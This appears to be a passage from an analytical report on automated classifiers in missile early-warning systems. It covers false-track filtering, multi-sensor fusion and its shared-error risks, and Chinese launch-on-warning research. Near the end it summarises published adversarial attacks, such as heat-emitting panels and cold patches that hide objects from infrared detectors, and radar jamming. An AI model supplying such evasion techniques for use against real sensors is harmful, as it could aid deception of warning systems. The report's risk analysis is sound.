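A compromise would be to hide most doubtful tracks but always show those that could matter in a nuclear attack, such as tracks that start at a known missile field or head for North America. This simple rule seems worth having, but the false tracks left on the screen would be the ones that could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. All five of the false launches in 1983 appeared to come from an American missile field, so a Soviet version of the rule would have shown Petrov all of them, though marking them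 "probably false" might have helped.

The Pentagon has not settled on one level of human control for its newer projects. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a call for software that would fuse radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile threats, with proposals due in September 2026. The software's alerts must carry a confidence score and must work whether an analyst decides each case, a person supervises the machine, or the process is fully automated. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. A person can review little in that time, so the time limit makes full automation more tempting.

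### Whether it entered service

Sodders wrote that the Space Force expected to accept the filter by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Northrop also gave a date of early 2025. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public notice that the filter entered service or that the Space Force dropped it. The lack of notice is weak evidence either way, because a $5.4 million update to a military system could easily go live without an announcement. Budget documents may show what happened.

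Meanwhile the Space Force has been replacing the ground software around it. The processing system that the squadron in Colorado took over in September 2025 is the second delivery of FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). The squadron had accepted the hardware in April 2024, and the second delivery added the programs that process the satellite data. Space Operations Command says FORGE is to serve both the present satellites and the next generation. Space Systems Command credits it with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster threat detection. SciTec wrote the processing programs, and SciTec (2025) says they use artificial intelligence and machine learning "throughout the stack".

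None of these three announcements mentions the false-track filter. It may be running in the older ground system or in FORGE, whose modular design is meant to let the government add programs from different suppliers. SciTec may equally have written its own filter. Sodders's 2023 account mentions only the insertion of Northrop's filter into the system then in operation.

SciTec says its programs "detect more and stealthier threats sooner", but it gives no figure for false tracks. More sensitive processing tends to produce more false tracks, so FORGE makes a good filter more necessary. A filter tuned to the old software would also need retraining, because its features would come from differently processed data. SciTec expected to make four more major deliveries in the following 24 months, and each could change the data again.

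The next generation of US missile-warning satellites will carry sensors meant to detect faster and dimmer missiles. The first of these satellites has been ready for launch since January 2026, according to Space Systems Command. It won't produce operational logs until it is in orbit, so a filter for its data will have to start with logs from older sensors or with simulations.

### How published classifiers tell one heat source from another

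Researchers have published a good deal on related problems, such as finding wildfires and gas leaks from orbit, and less on simulated rockets. Their methods are the best available guide to how a filter like Northrop's could work.

Every such system first has to pick out suspicious points in an image. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) summarises the usual method for fires, which is to find pixels hotter than their surroundings and then apply rules to exclude sun glint and hot ground. The paper replaces this with a small neural network, a program that tunes its many adjustable numbers on examples. The network takes up less than a megabyte, so it can run on a satellite. Because fires occupy very few pixels, plain accuracy would have made the network look better than it was. The paper instead uses average precision, which measures what share of the network's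 detections are real across many thresholds.

Networks that find small infrared targets either locate each target as an object or decide for every pixel whether it belongs to a target, according to the second part of *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). The first part of the survey, which covers more than 1,000 papers from 30 years, concludes that most deep networks for this task still need work before they can run in real time. This may be one reason to leave the first step to older programs and use machine learning only on the tracks they produce, as Northrop's filter does.

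Scientists who search for methane leaks have built something very close to that second step. In *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026), one network outlines possible plumes in satellite images, and a random forest then decides which are genuine. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the trees vote on the answer. The forest does not look at the image itself. It receives a few summary numbers, two of which are

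contrast = mean inside the core ÷ mean around it

z-score = (mean inside the core − mean around it) ÷ spread of the values around it

The core is the densest cluster of high readings within the outline. A real plume should stand out more sharply on both measures than a patch of noisy background. For a missile track, the equivalent numbers would include average speed, rate of climb and change in brightness. The researchers trained the forest on plumes recorded from an aircraft during 52 flights between 2021 and 2023, then applied it to satellite data. A warning filter would face a similar change in data source with each new generation of sensors.

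A physical model can also check a classifier's results. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes such a system for a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The traditional program, which looks for a gas's known absorption pattern in each pixel, gives too many false alarms on its own. Machine learning models therefore pick candidates by shape, and a physical model of how the gas absorbs light scores them. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone and found 157 methane sources that earlier searches of two years of data had missed. This approach would suit missile tracks well, since a rocket's acceleration, staging and burn time must stay within known limits.

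The nearest published work on missiles themselves is López García's (2026) master's thesis, *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, which simulated thousands of powered flights by ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and rockets bound for orbit. To classify a new rocket at a given altitude, the program compares its speed, its acceleration and the angle of its path to the horizontal with those of the simulated rockets at that altitude. It then finds the 25 closest matches and chooses the most common type among them, giving closer matches more weight. The method compares rockets by altitude because the launch time is unknown when a satellite first detects a rocket above the clouds.

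With speed and angle alone, the success rate fell as the rockets climbed towards 100 kilometres, where the three types fly most alike, and rose again above that. The most frequent error was to take a ballistic missile for a space launch, which is the more dangerous way round. Adding acceleration improved the results at every altitude. A bigger gain came from using the whole flight so far, by adding up the evidence from each measurement:

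score of a class = log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₜ

P₁ to Pₜ are the probabilities the program gave that class at successive moments. With this change it classified every test rocket correctly at several altitudes, and the remaining errors were confusions between ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The sum treats each measurement as independent evidence, but successive positions of one rocket are closely related, so the total will make the program look surer than it should be.

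Noise made the early part of the flight harder. An infrared satellite measures only direction, so fixing a position takes at least two satellites. López García gave the sensors angular errors of 15 to 60 microradians. At 36,000 kilometres, 15 microradians amounts to about 540 metres. Speed is calculated from the difference between positions, so two positions 0.1 seconds apart, each wrong by 540 metres, typically give a speed that is wrong by over seven kilometres a second. If the positions are ten seconds apart, the error drops to about 76 metres a second. A filter that relies on speed therefore needs some seconds of tracking data before its output is very useful, whatever kind of classifier it uses.

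Other programs analyze brightness. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, trained a network on simulated 80-second brightness curves of cones, cylinders and prisms that wobble or tumble through space, as viewed from the ground. The network sorted the curves into eight classes with 86% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of its improvement over other networks came from processing long stretches of the curve at once. An older way to compare curves, dynamic time warping, stretches or squeezes one curve in time until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. Ajayi (2025), in *Advanced EO/IR sensor data analysis*, used it to clean up and classify tracks from optical and infrared sensors. This method would suit missiles that follow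 the same sequence of burns at slightly different rates.

Nearly all the rocket studies use simulated data because governments do not release recordings of missile plumes. These simulations have become quite detailed. Researchers interviewed by the German science news service idw generate image sequences of a hypothetical launch up to the burnout of the last stage, including the plume and the viewing geometry. They found that choosing the right infrared band makes a launch much easier to detect against sunlit ground. But when the training and test examples come from the same simulator, as in López García's thesis, a high score shows that the classifier works on that simulator's data, but not necessarily on real launches.

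López García's program has no class for things that are not rockets, so if a forest fire ever produced a track, the program would give it one of its three labels. It also has no "unknown" class, which would have suited the Norwegian rocket of 1995, but comparing each track with its nearest neighbours would be a simple way to add one. If even the most similar simulated rockets differ greatly from the track, the program could report that it does not recognise the object and leave the track on the operator's screen.

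## China's research on fused warning and the value of independent sensors

Northrop's filter works on tracks from one kind of sensor, whereas sensor fusion combines data from several. Chinese military researchers have published studies on fusion for recognising ballistic missiles, and in September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for fusion software to deal with missile and space threats. Fusion can detect a missile sooner and more reliably than one sensor can, but it can also weaken the protection that comes from having two sensors that go wrong for different reasons. How much it weakens that protection depends mainly on the stage of processing at which the data are combined.

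### Raw data, features or verdicts

If an infrared satellite and a radar both observe a rising missile, engineers could feed the satellite's pixels and the radar's echoes straight into one program. Fusing raw data discards nothing, but the measurements have to be of a comparable kind and line up in space and time. It therefore suits two infrared satellites watching the same plume better than a satellite and a radar.

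Engineers could fuse features instead. One program reduces the satellite's images to a few numbers, such as brightness and burn time, and another reduces the radar's echoes to speed and height. A single classifier then combines these numbers into one result.

They could also fuse decisions. Each sensor would have its own classifier, which decides whether there is a missile without using the other sensor's data, and a final rule would combine the decisions. The rule might give more weight to the more reliable sensor or, more strictly, require both to agree, as dual phenomenology does.

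Verdicts are easy to check, but they leave out how strong the evidence was. Bayes' rule measures that strength with a ratio, which is how many times likelier the data are if there is a missile than if there isn't. Suppose each classifier reports a missile only when its ratio reaches 100. A faint launch gives a ratio of 20 at the satellite and 25 at the radar, so both classifiers report nothing, and no rule for combining their verdicts can detect the launch. A program that had the underlying data could multiply the ratios to get 500, provided the sensors' errors are independent.

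The same choice arises with successive images from a single satellite. Li, Yan and colleagues (2020) compare two kinds of program in *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite*. The more common kind applies a threshold to each image and then joins the surviving points into tracks. The other follows every candidate through several images and applies the threshold to the whole path. According to the review, the second kind gives fewer false alarms and finds fainter targets, but needs so much computing and memory that it struggles to run in real time.

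Designers therefore have good reason to combine data early. *A Survey of Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Passive RF and EO Information* (2021), which covers ways of combining radio receivers with cameras, found that fusing features worked better than fusing verdicts. But the survey evaluated neural networks by accuracy, which mostly reflects common errors. A false alarm in nuclear warning is most dangerous when both sensors are wrong at once, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably include very few such cases.

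### Independent errors and shared ones

If the satellite and the radar each give a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour once in 1,000 × 1,000 hours. That is one hour in a million, or about once in 114 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both at once. The chance that both are wrong together is

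P(both false) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

Here p is each sensor's false-alarm rate and β is the share of its false alarms with a common cause. The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The second term, for errors that coincide by chance, is about 0.0000009. The total is about 1 in 20,000, roughly fifty times the rate if the sensors' errors were independent.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Both sensors wrong together | Average interval |
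|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 57 years |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 10 years |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 2 years |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 7 months |

These rates are invented, and there appears to be no published estimate of the shared portion for any real warning system. That portion would be hard to measure because joint false alarms are so rare. The formula still shows that shared errors outweigh coincidences when β is larger than p, so with good sensors even a very small β is enough.

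This limits what a classifier on each sensor can achieve. If each classifier removed 80% of the false alarms peculiar to its own sensor, the cut reported for Northrop's filter, but none of the shared ones, joint false alarms would fall only from 1 in 19,600 hours to 1 in 20,000. A third sensor would not help if the common cause reached it too. If the cause did not reach it, and it was as reliable as the others, all three would be wrong together only about once in 20 million hours. Adding a sensor that has little in common with the others is therefore more useful than improving the existing ones.

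Satellites and radars detect different things, but their data tend to travel over some of the same links and reach the same computers. The American instruction of 2011 that Hayes analysed describes one precaution against this. The system sends each detection over two routes, a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, and the receiving centre has to delete the second copy. If it failed to, one detection could be counted as two.

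Machine learning adds another kind of common cause of error. If one team trained the satellite's and radar's classifiers on the same simulated attacks, a wrong assumption in the simulation could cause errors in both, even though the two programs never exchanged data. Fusing raw data or features makes the sensors even less independent, because a single program interprets the data from all of them, and a fault in that program affects them all.

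### China's move towards launch on warning

China long kept a small nuclear force and counted on enough of it surviving an attack to strike back. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", a capability similar to launch on warning. Princeton called adopting such a capability a major departure from decades of Chinese policy in a seminar notice. China still says it will never use nuclear weapons first, but it would break that promise by accident if it launched a counterstrike because of a false alarm.

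The Pentagon's report describes most parts of China's warning and launch system. China put two more satellites with likely infrared sensors into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away and can probably corroborate the satellites' alerts. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, and in December 2024 they launched several ICBMs in quick succession.

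So China probably has two kinds of sensor that could check each other, but the report does not establish whether officers must wait for both. Waiting would use up much of the time available to respond. China has not published how much warning its radars give. If they gave about ten minutes, as American radars on home territory do, satellites would be the only source for roughly a quarter of an hour after the alert, and any "fused" result in that time would come from the satellites alone.

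### What the Chinese studies propose

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, searched Chinese military writing and technical journals for signs of how the PLA plans to handle false alarms. They conclude that it prefers technical remedies to rules that would slow a response. As evidence that speed comes first, they cite the 2020 edition of a military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, which stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, in which the main worry was missing a real attack. More recently, an official at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

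Several of the technical studies combine sensors. One, by people associated with the PLA's missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, aimed to make the detection of ballistic missiles faster and more automatic. *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (2017) is by Li, Zhou and colleagues, whose affiliations include the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan and a numbered PLA unit. They fed several features from several sensors into a fuzzy neural network, which can treat an input as belonging partly to a category, such as "fairly fast". The program combines its results from successive moments until the combined figure reaches a threshold. In the team's experiment, the method was effective and resisted noise.

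That stopping rule is efficient when each measurement adds independent evidence, but risky when one lasting cause produces all the evidence. Suppose each measurement is three times as likely with a missile as without one. Multiplying the ratios for five measurements gives 3⁵, or 243, which would clear a threshold of 100. But if a single patch of glare produced all five, the combined ratio should be little more than 3. The program's designers would have to allow for this, for example by giving less weight to a measurement that closely resembles the previous one.

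Chinese researchers also fuse decisions. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* combines the separate decisions of several recognition methods, weighting each by its reliability and its agreement with the rest. In simulations, the model suppressed outliers and tolerated errors. Suppressing outliers helps when they are wrong, but it also suppresses the correct result when a common cause has misled the majority. If the same reflection dazzled several satellites while a lone radar detected nothing, the radar would lose its influence under this scheme. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* also fuses decisions. Its references include work from the 1990s on combining classifiers for missile defence, so the idea is neither new nor particular to China.

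Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026) use another clue, the difference between an object's measured track and the path a model predicts, in *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*.

Richter's 2025 article for Jamestown describes some Chinese analysts who believe artificial intelligence could screen incoming warning data and separate false warnings from real ones, giving leaders more time. Other Chinese writers in the article doubt this, partly because there is so little good data on nuclear attacks to train a model on, and partly because an enemy might deceive the model.

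### What a single score hides

Richter and Tom object to fusion mainly because it makes it harder to trace a detection back to the sensor it came from. To apply the two-sensor rule, an officer has to know separately what the satellite and the radar detected. If the command centre receives one combined result, the officer cannot tell whether the two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other. Richter and Tom argue that, under the time pressure of a possible attack, operators may rely on a high-confidence fused result without checking whether two separate systems agree.

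The evidence ratios show how this could happen. A ratio of 1 means that the data favour neither possibility, and a ratio below 1 counts against a missile. All four situations in this invented example produce the same fused figure:

| Situation | Satellite | Radar | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors give moderate evidence of a missile | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Very strong satellite detection, but the radar finds nothing where the missile should be | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
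| Satellite detection, with the missile still below the radar's horizon | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Radar detection, with the satellite out of service | 1 | 500 | 500 |

A rule that required a ratio of at least 10 from each sensor would accept only the top row. The second row resembles how the Soviet alarm of 1983 would have looked once the radars had had time to detect any missiles. The satellite program's top reliability rating could have outweighed the lack of radar detections.

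The United States keeps the two kinds of sensor separate in at least one respect. Under the 2011 instruction, Hayes explains, the infrared system and the radar system each get a colour for how much of a threat area they cover: green for 75% or more, yellow for 25% up to 75%, and red for less. Officers can therefore see when a second kind of sensor is unavailable. The American system does fuse data within one kind of sensor, as the satellite control station combines satellite data into a single event report.

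### How much the Chinese evidence can support

Richter and Tom write in their article's summary that China "likely lacks" the two-sensor safeguard. Their conclusion is more careful and fits the evidence better. There they write that the secrecy around China's warning system makes this hard to judge with high confidence, and that China does not seem to be prioritizing a robust version of the rule for now.

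The evidence consists largely of journal articles, which are a poor guide to procedure. Engineering journals publish new methods and have little reason to publish a rule that a duty officer must wait for the radar. The American instruction of 2011 became public only in 2018, after a Freedom of Information Act request, and no comparable Chinese document appears to be public. Someone inferring American practice from the fusion papers of the 1990s could have concluded that the United States was about to give up its two-sensor rule too.

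It is also unclear how many of these studies concern nuclear warning. "Recognising" a ballistic missile target often means picking out the warhead from the debris and decoys around it so that an interceptor can hit it. The 2017 study cites a book on recognising missiles by radar and a paper on judging whether an interceptor has succeeded, which suggests an interest in missile defence. Richter and Tom think Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft serves air and missile defence rather than a nuclear counterstrike, but they do not explain why the ballistic-missile studies should be read differently.

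They would change their minds if they saw evidence that fused output only advises officers and does not form the basis for using nuclear weapons. Evidence of "dual algorithms", with a separate program assessing the data from each type of sensor, would also count, as would more discussion of false alarms among Chinese leaders. They find few of these signs in Chinese journals at present.

The 2020 review by Li, Yan and colleagues, which Richter and Tom cite as an example of technical remedies, proposes a separate program to classify only infrared alerts. Its developers would first build a library of known causes of false alarms, using records of hot spots on the ground, maps of how strongly the surface reflects light, weather-satellite data and predicted satellite orbits. When a detection crossed the alert threshold, the program would compare its features with the library. If they matched a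 known cause, the program would advise the operators to help them judge the alert, and would log the event to improve the library.

It is only a proposal in a review article whose lead author was a doctoral student, so it is no better evidence of Chinese procedure than the fusion studies are. The review also wrongly lists the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 among the false alarms of infrared satellites, although neither came from a satellite. Its separate proposal, to use artificial intelligence to spot failing equipment from long records of how satellites and ground stations normally behave, would have been more useful in 1980. The review reports that American satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which 403 were missiles, or about one in 20. This adds to the doubts about the Space Force's ratio of one in 1,200.

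In 2021, a writer in the PLA's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automatic nuclear retaliation. In 2024, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that false alarms become more likely when the major powers raise the readiness of their forces. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that year that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom infer from this that Chinese leaders see the danger, and they think China is unlikely to have automated retaliation. However, the person making the decision could still have only a fused score to base it on.

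There is thus not enough evidence to say what Chinese officers would do during an alarm. The warning about fused verdicts does not depend on their behavior and would apply equally to an American or Russian system.

### The case for fusing anyway

Richter and Tom write that fusion reduces the effect of noise or error in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection. *Multisensor Fusion*, a textbook chapter, adds that fusion resists decoys, camouflage and jamming, and that one sensor may detect a target in fog when another cannot.

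A strict two-sensor rule misses more attacks than a single sensor would. Suppose each sensor detects 99% of attacks and their failures are independent. If both must detect an attack before it is reported, the share of missed attacks roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. If either is enough, misses fall to 1 in 10,000, but false alarms nearly double. A fused score allows something in between, because strong evidence from one sensor can make up for weak evidence from the other. The strict rule also stops working when one kind of sensor is out of service, and an attacker would want to disable one early. A fused program could keep working with the remaining sensors, though its score would be less reliable.

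Fusion may matter most for detecting bombers and cruise missiles, where the two-sensor rule is hardest to apply. Richter and Tom note that these give off little heat compared with a ballistic missile and do not follow predictable paths, so satellites are poor at confirming what radar detects. Combining many weak signals may be the only way to find them.

Faster warning may not give commanders more time to decide. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that it may shorten the time for interpreting the warning, consulting others and reconsidering. In principle, an earlier alert should lengthen that time, since the missiles take just as long to arrive. Commanders would lose time only if they also set an earlier deadline for responding, which is a matter of procedure that software cannot settle.

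### The Pentagon's request

The request for fusion software that Peck reported came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes software that should fuse live video and satellite imagery with radar data and classified intelligence reports, distinguish objects that fly close together, keep its models of foreign weapons up to date, and attribute events to particular threats.

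Peck links the request to missile defence, where operators have few interceptors and little time to decide where to send them. The request does not mention nuclear warning, but missile defence and nuclear warning share satellites. A successful prototype could also lead to a production contract without further competition, which other parts of the department could use.

If a warning score includes intelligence reports, the same information can count twice. Intelligence about a crisis affects the estimated base rate of attack, so the software may raise its score when tension is high. An officer who knows about the tension may then take the score more seriously for the same reason. A score based only on sensor data would avoid this.

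DIU also does not define the "confidence" score that the alerts must include, so an operator could see different figures for the same track, depending on the chance of attack the software assumes at the start. The fused ratio of 500 in the example above would give a confidence of 99.8% if the software started from even odds, but about 1 in 20,000 if it started from the earlier illustrative chance of attack on an ordinary day, 1 in 10 million in any hour.

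DIU's requirement that outputs have "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance" could help with Richter and Tom's objection. Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, and it may not be enough alone. A note that an alert draws on one satellite and one radar would be true of both of the top two rows in the table of ratios, even though the radar found nothing in one of them.

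The display can show each sensor's own verdict beside the fused score. If the system fuses verdicts, the display only has to include them. If it fuses features, engineers can run a separate classifier for each sensor, which adds little computing compared with the fusion itself. They can also rerun the fused program with one sensor left out, provided they trained it to cope with missing data. In the second row of the table, the score would jump from 500 to 10,000 without the radar and drop to 0.05 without the satellite, making the disagreement obvious. If the system fuses raw data, engineers would have to keep a separate chain of programs for each sensor, which costs more but is the best protection against a fault in the fusion program.

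The display would also need to show when a sensor could not have detected an attack yet, since a lack of radar detections means little in the first minutes, as in 1983.

The separate verdicts make a difference only if the rules refer to them. The Joint Chiefs' order of June 1980 relied on direct sensor data rather than the computers' output. A similar order today could use the fused score to draw officers' attention to a track, but allow a change in nuclear alert only when the satellite and radar verdicts agree. Fusion would then let officers start their assessment sooner, while the final check would still depend on the separate sensors.

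This arrangement assumes that a person reads the display, but DIU also wants the software to feed its results directly into automated command-and-control systems. Those systems can check whether the sensors agree only if they receive each sensor's results separately, so the requirement to show separate results would have to cover the machine interface as well as the display.

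## Unfamiliar and deceptive inputs: what experiments show about classifiers

Fusion software and false-track filters depend on data that engineers have collected or simulated. A classifier can go wrong if conditions have since changed or if an enemy deliberately alters what the sensors pick up. Governments do not publish tests of how missile-warning software handles either problem, so the evidence comes from research on other infrared, radar and satellite images.

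### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two forms of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same. A new satellite sensor, an unusual launch site or wartime fires would cause this, and the sun glint of 1983 was probably an example. In a semantic shift, the classes change, for example when an enemy fields a type of missile that the classifier has no label for.

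Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those two places, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory, a city and a wood, where random guessing would score 2.5%. It had partly learned the ground instead of the vehicles. A network trained on images with the vehicles erased still scored 75.6% in the familiar places, but only 6.9% in the new ones. When Shaya erased the surroundings instead, accuracy in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the background explains only part of the loss.

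A classifier could use the launch site as the same kind of shortcut. If every rocket recorded from one stretch of sea had been a research rocket, the classifier might learn to treat any launch from there as harmless.

Another of Shaya's experiments is relevant to new missile types. The network had examples of 30 vehicle types from two radar angles, 45 degrees apart, and of ten other types from only one of those angles. At the other angle, it recognised the ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no examples of any vehicle at that angle. Adding examples of the 30 types made recognition of the ten worse because the network assigned 89.5% of their images to types among the 30. Shaya calls these errors confident, but the paper reports only which type the network chose, not its scores.

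A change of sensor can cause a similar drop in performance. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, used recordings of the same drone flights by two heat-sensitive cameras. A detector trained and tested on the sharper camera's images reached an average precision of 0.690, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector trained on the other camera's images reached only 0.459 on the same test. When tested on the less sharp camera's images, the detector trained on the sharper camera scored 0.614, almost as high as the 0.625 of the detector trained on the less sharp one. One pair of cameras is weak evidence, but the large drop came in moving from the less sharp camera to the sharper one, and engineers face a similar move with warning satellites, where they have logs from older sensors and need a filter for newer ones.

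The same researchers also tested detectors on a large and varied collection of drone footage. When a program had been trained on that collection, 3% of its detections were false. When a program had been trained on other footage, as many as 76% were false. All these false detections scored above the confidence threshold, which the researchers had set low, at 0.25. The program trained on the collection still missed 49% of drones in ordinary scenes and 72% when several other objects were moving, as is likely in wartime.

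### How confident the programs were when wrong

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured classifiers' confidence directly. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image-processing models and added five grades of simulated cloud to satellite and aerial photographs. Average accuracy was 84% on clear images, 34% at grade 3 and 15% at grade 5. Simulated sensor noise cut accuracy to 15% by grade 3.

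To compare confidence with accuracy, they sorted the predictions into 15 groups by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

A model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero. On clear images the error was about 0.04. At the third grade of cloud it was 0.40 for models first trained on satellite and aerial images, and 0.24 for those first trained on ordinary photographs. Nearly all of this error was overconfidence, so adding it to the accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 58% to 74% for models that were right about a third of the time. Confidence fell under cloud, but much less than accuracy did.

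These figures are probably worse than those a warning system would produce. At the fifth grade, cloud covers the whole image, and no program could classify what it hides, though a good one would report very low confidence. Lehmann and colleagues also cite a benchmark of real shifts, such as new regions and sensors, in which models lost only about 15 to 20 percent.

### Programs that decline to answer

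Engineers can let a classifier abstain, which in a warning system should mean leaving the track on the operator's screen. The simplest method is to abstain whenever the classifier's stated confidence is low. When Lehmann and colleagues set aside the least confident 10% of predictions, accuracy rose on clear images. The gain shrank to nothing as the images got worse, and a few models became less accurate than they were without abstaining. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also found that abstaining helped less as the inputs differed more from the training data, in tests that included corrupted photographs and cancer images from a hospital not represented in that data.

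A common way to correct a classifier's confidence is to divide its raw scores by a constant chosen on clear images. This did not help the satellite-trained models at the third grade of cloud, where their calibration error was 0.403 with the correction and 0.400 without it. A different type of classifier, based on a statistical model called a Gaussian process, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images.

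A second method ignores the stated confidence and measures how far an input lies from the training examples. Inside a neural network, each image becomes a list of numbers, and similar images usually get similar lists. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, who work mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, calculated

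distance of an image = length of (its list − the closest list from the training data)

after scaling every list to the same length. They set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar images would exceed it, and flagged anything beyond it as unfamiliar. The task was to recognise military vehicles in real radar images after training on simulated ones, much as a missile classifier would have to learn attacks from simulations. The table gives the range over four networks.

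| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the noise added in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | Does not apply |
| Random noise | 100% | Does not apply |

The method flagged every plainly foreign input. It predicted errors poorly, though, because it also flagged most of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks nearly always classified correctly. On the 1,345 real images from a similar angle, the best of the four networks was right 87% of the time. Excluding the 432 images the method flagged would have raised its accuracy to 92% on the rest, but the network had classified 336 of those 432 correctly.

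Referring that many tracks to operators would undo much of a filter's benefit. By the Space Force's figures, an 80% cut removes about 5,200 of 6,500 tracks a month. If the filter abstained on 30% of those 5,200, about 1,560 would go back to the operators and the cut would shrink to 56%.

Chance also had a large effect. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. All 50 scored between 88% and 98% on images like those in training, but between 10.5% and 95.6% on the real images from the steeper angle. That set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, which exaggerates the spread. Still, ordinary testing would not have shown which copies to trust.

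Other researchers add a second program to the classifier. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, leave the main classifier unchanged and train another network to score whether an object belongs to the class the main classifier chose. Ekim and Tadesse (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, train a detector on a model's internal numbers, using a sample of unlabelled images from the places where the model will work. That would suit a warning system quite well, since satellites constantly record unlabelled background, but the sample would not include wartime clutter until a war had begun.

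Shaya proposes a rule that needs no training. Radar operators know the angle of each image, so a program can refer an image to an analyst if its angle is far from the nearest example of each vehicle. A similar rule for missile warning could refer any track from an area, sensor or software version with few recorded launches. It would not flag a new missile fired from a familiar site, but it would catch several of the likely shifts and does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

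### Tests in which researchers fooled classifiers

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get it wrong. Most published infrared attacks try to hide an object. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a panel that changes how much heat it gives off so that infrared detectors miss the object carrying it. The attack succeeded in 95.59% of digital tests and in up to 91.55% of physical tests in wild and urban surroundings. The method relies on knowing a detector's inner workings, but its designers built it to work on other types of detector too, so an attacker might not need access to the one in use.

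*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) uses cold patches on clothing to hide pedestrians from an infrared camera on a tripod. The same pattern is used for everyone. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) also hides people, and it criticizes earlier work for inconsistent evaluation methods. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a figure like 91.55% applies to one set of conditions.

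Some attacks need only a model's answers, not access to its inner workings. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes one that repeatedly adjusts its inputs based on those answers. It can cause either a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer, and it needs up to 65% fewer queries than earlier methods. Existing defences failed against it, but a new one designed for this attack scored up to 99% on a measure that combines misses and false detections. An attacker who knew about the new defence could presumably adapt.

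Radar deception is older and usually aims at the radar itself. Jammers can record a radar's pulses, alter them and send them back, which creates realistic false targets. This can cause both false alarms and missed detections, according to *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition*. The paper presents a program that recognises the type of jamming from a few examples. Success rates for such jamming against missile-warning radars do not appear to be public.

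### What a deceiver might want

An enemy could try to fake an attack, hide a real one, or cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing the system.

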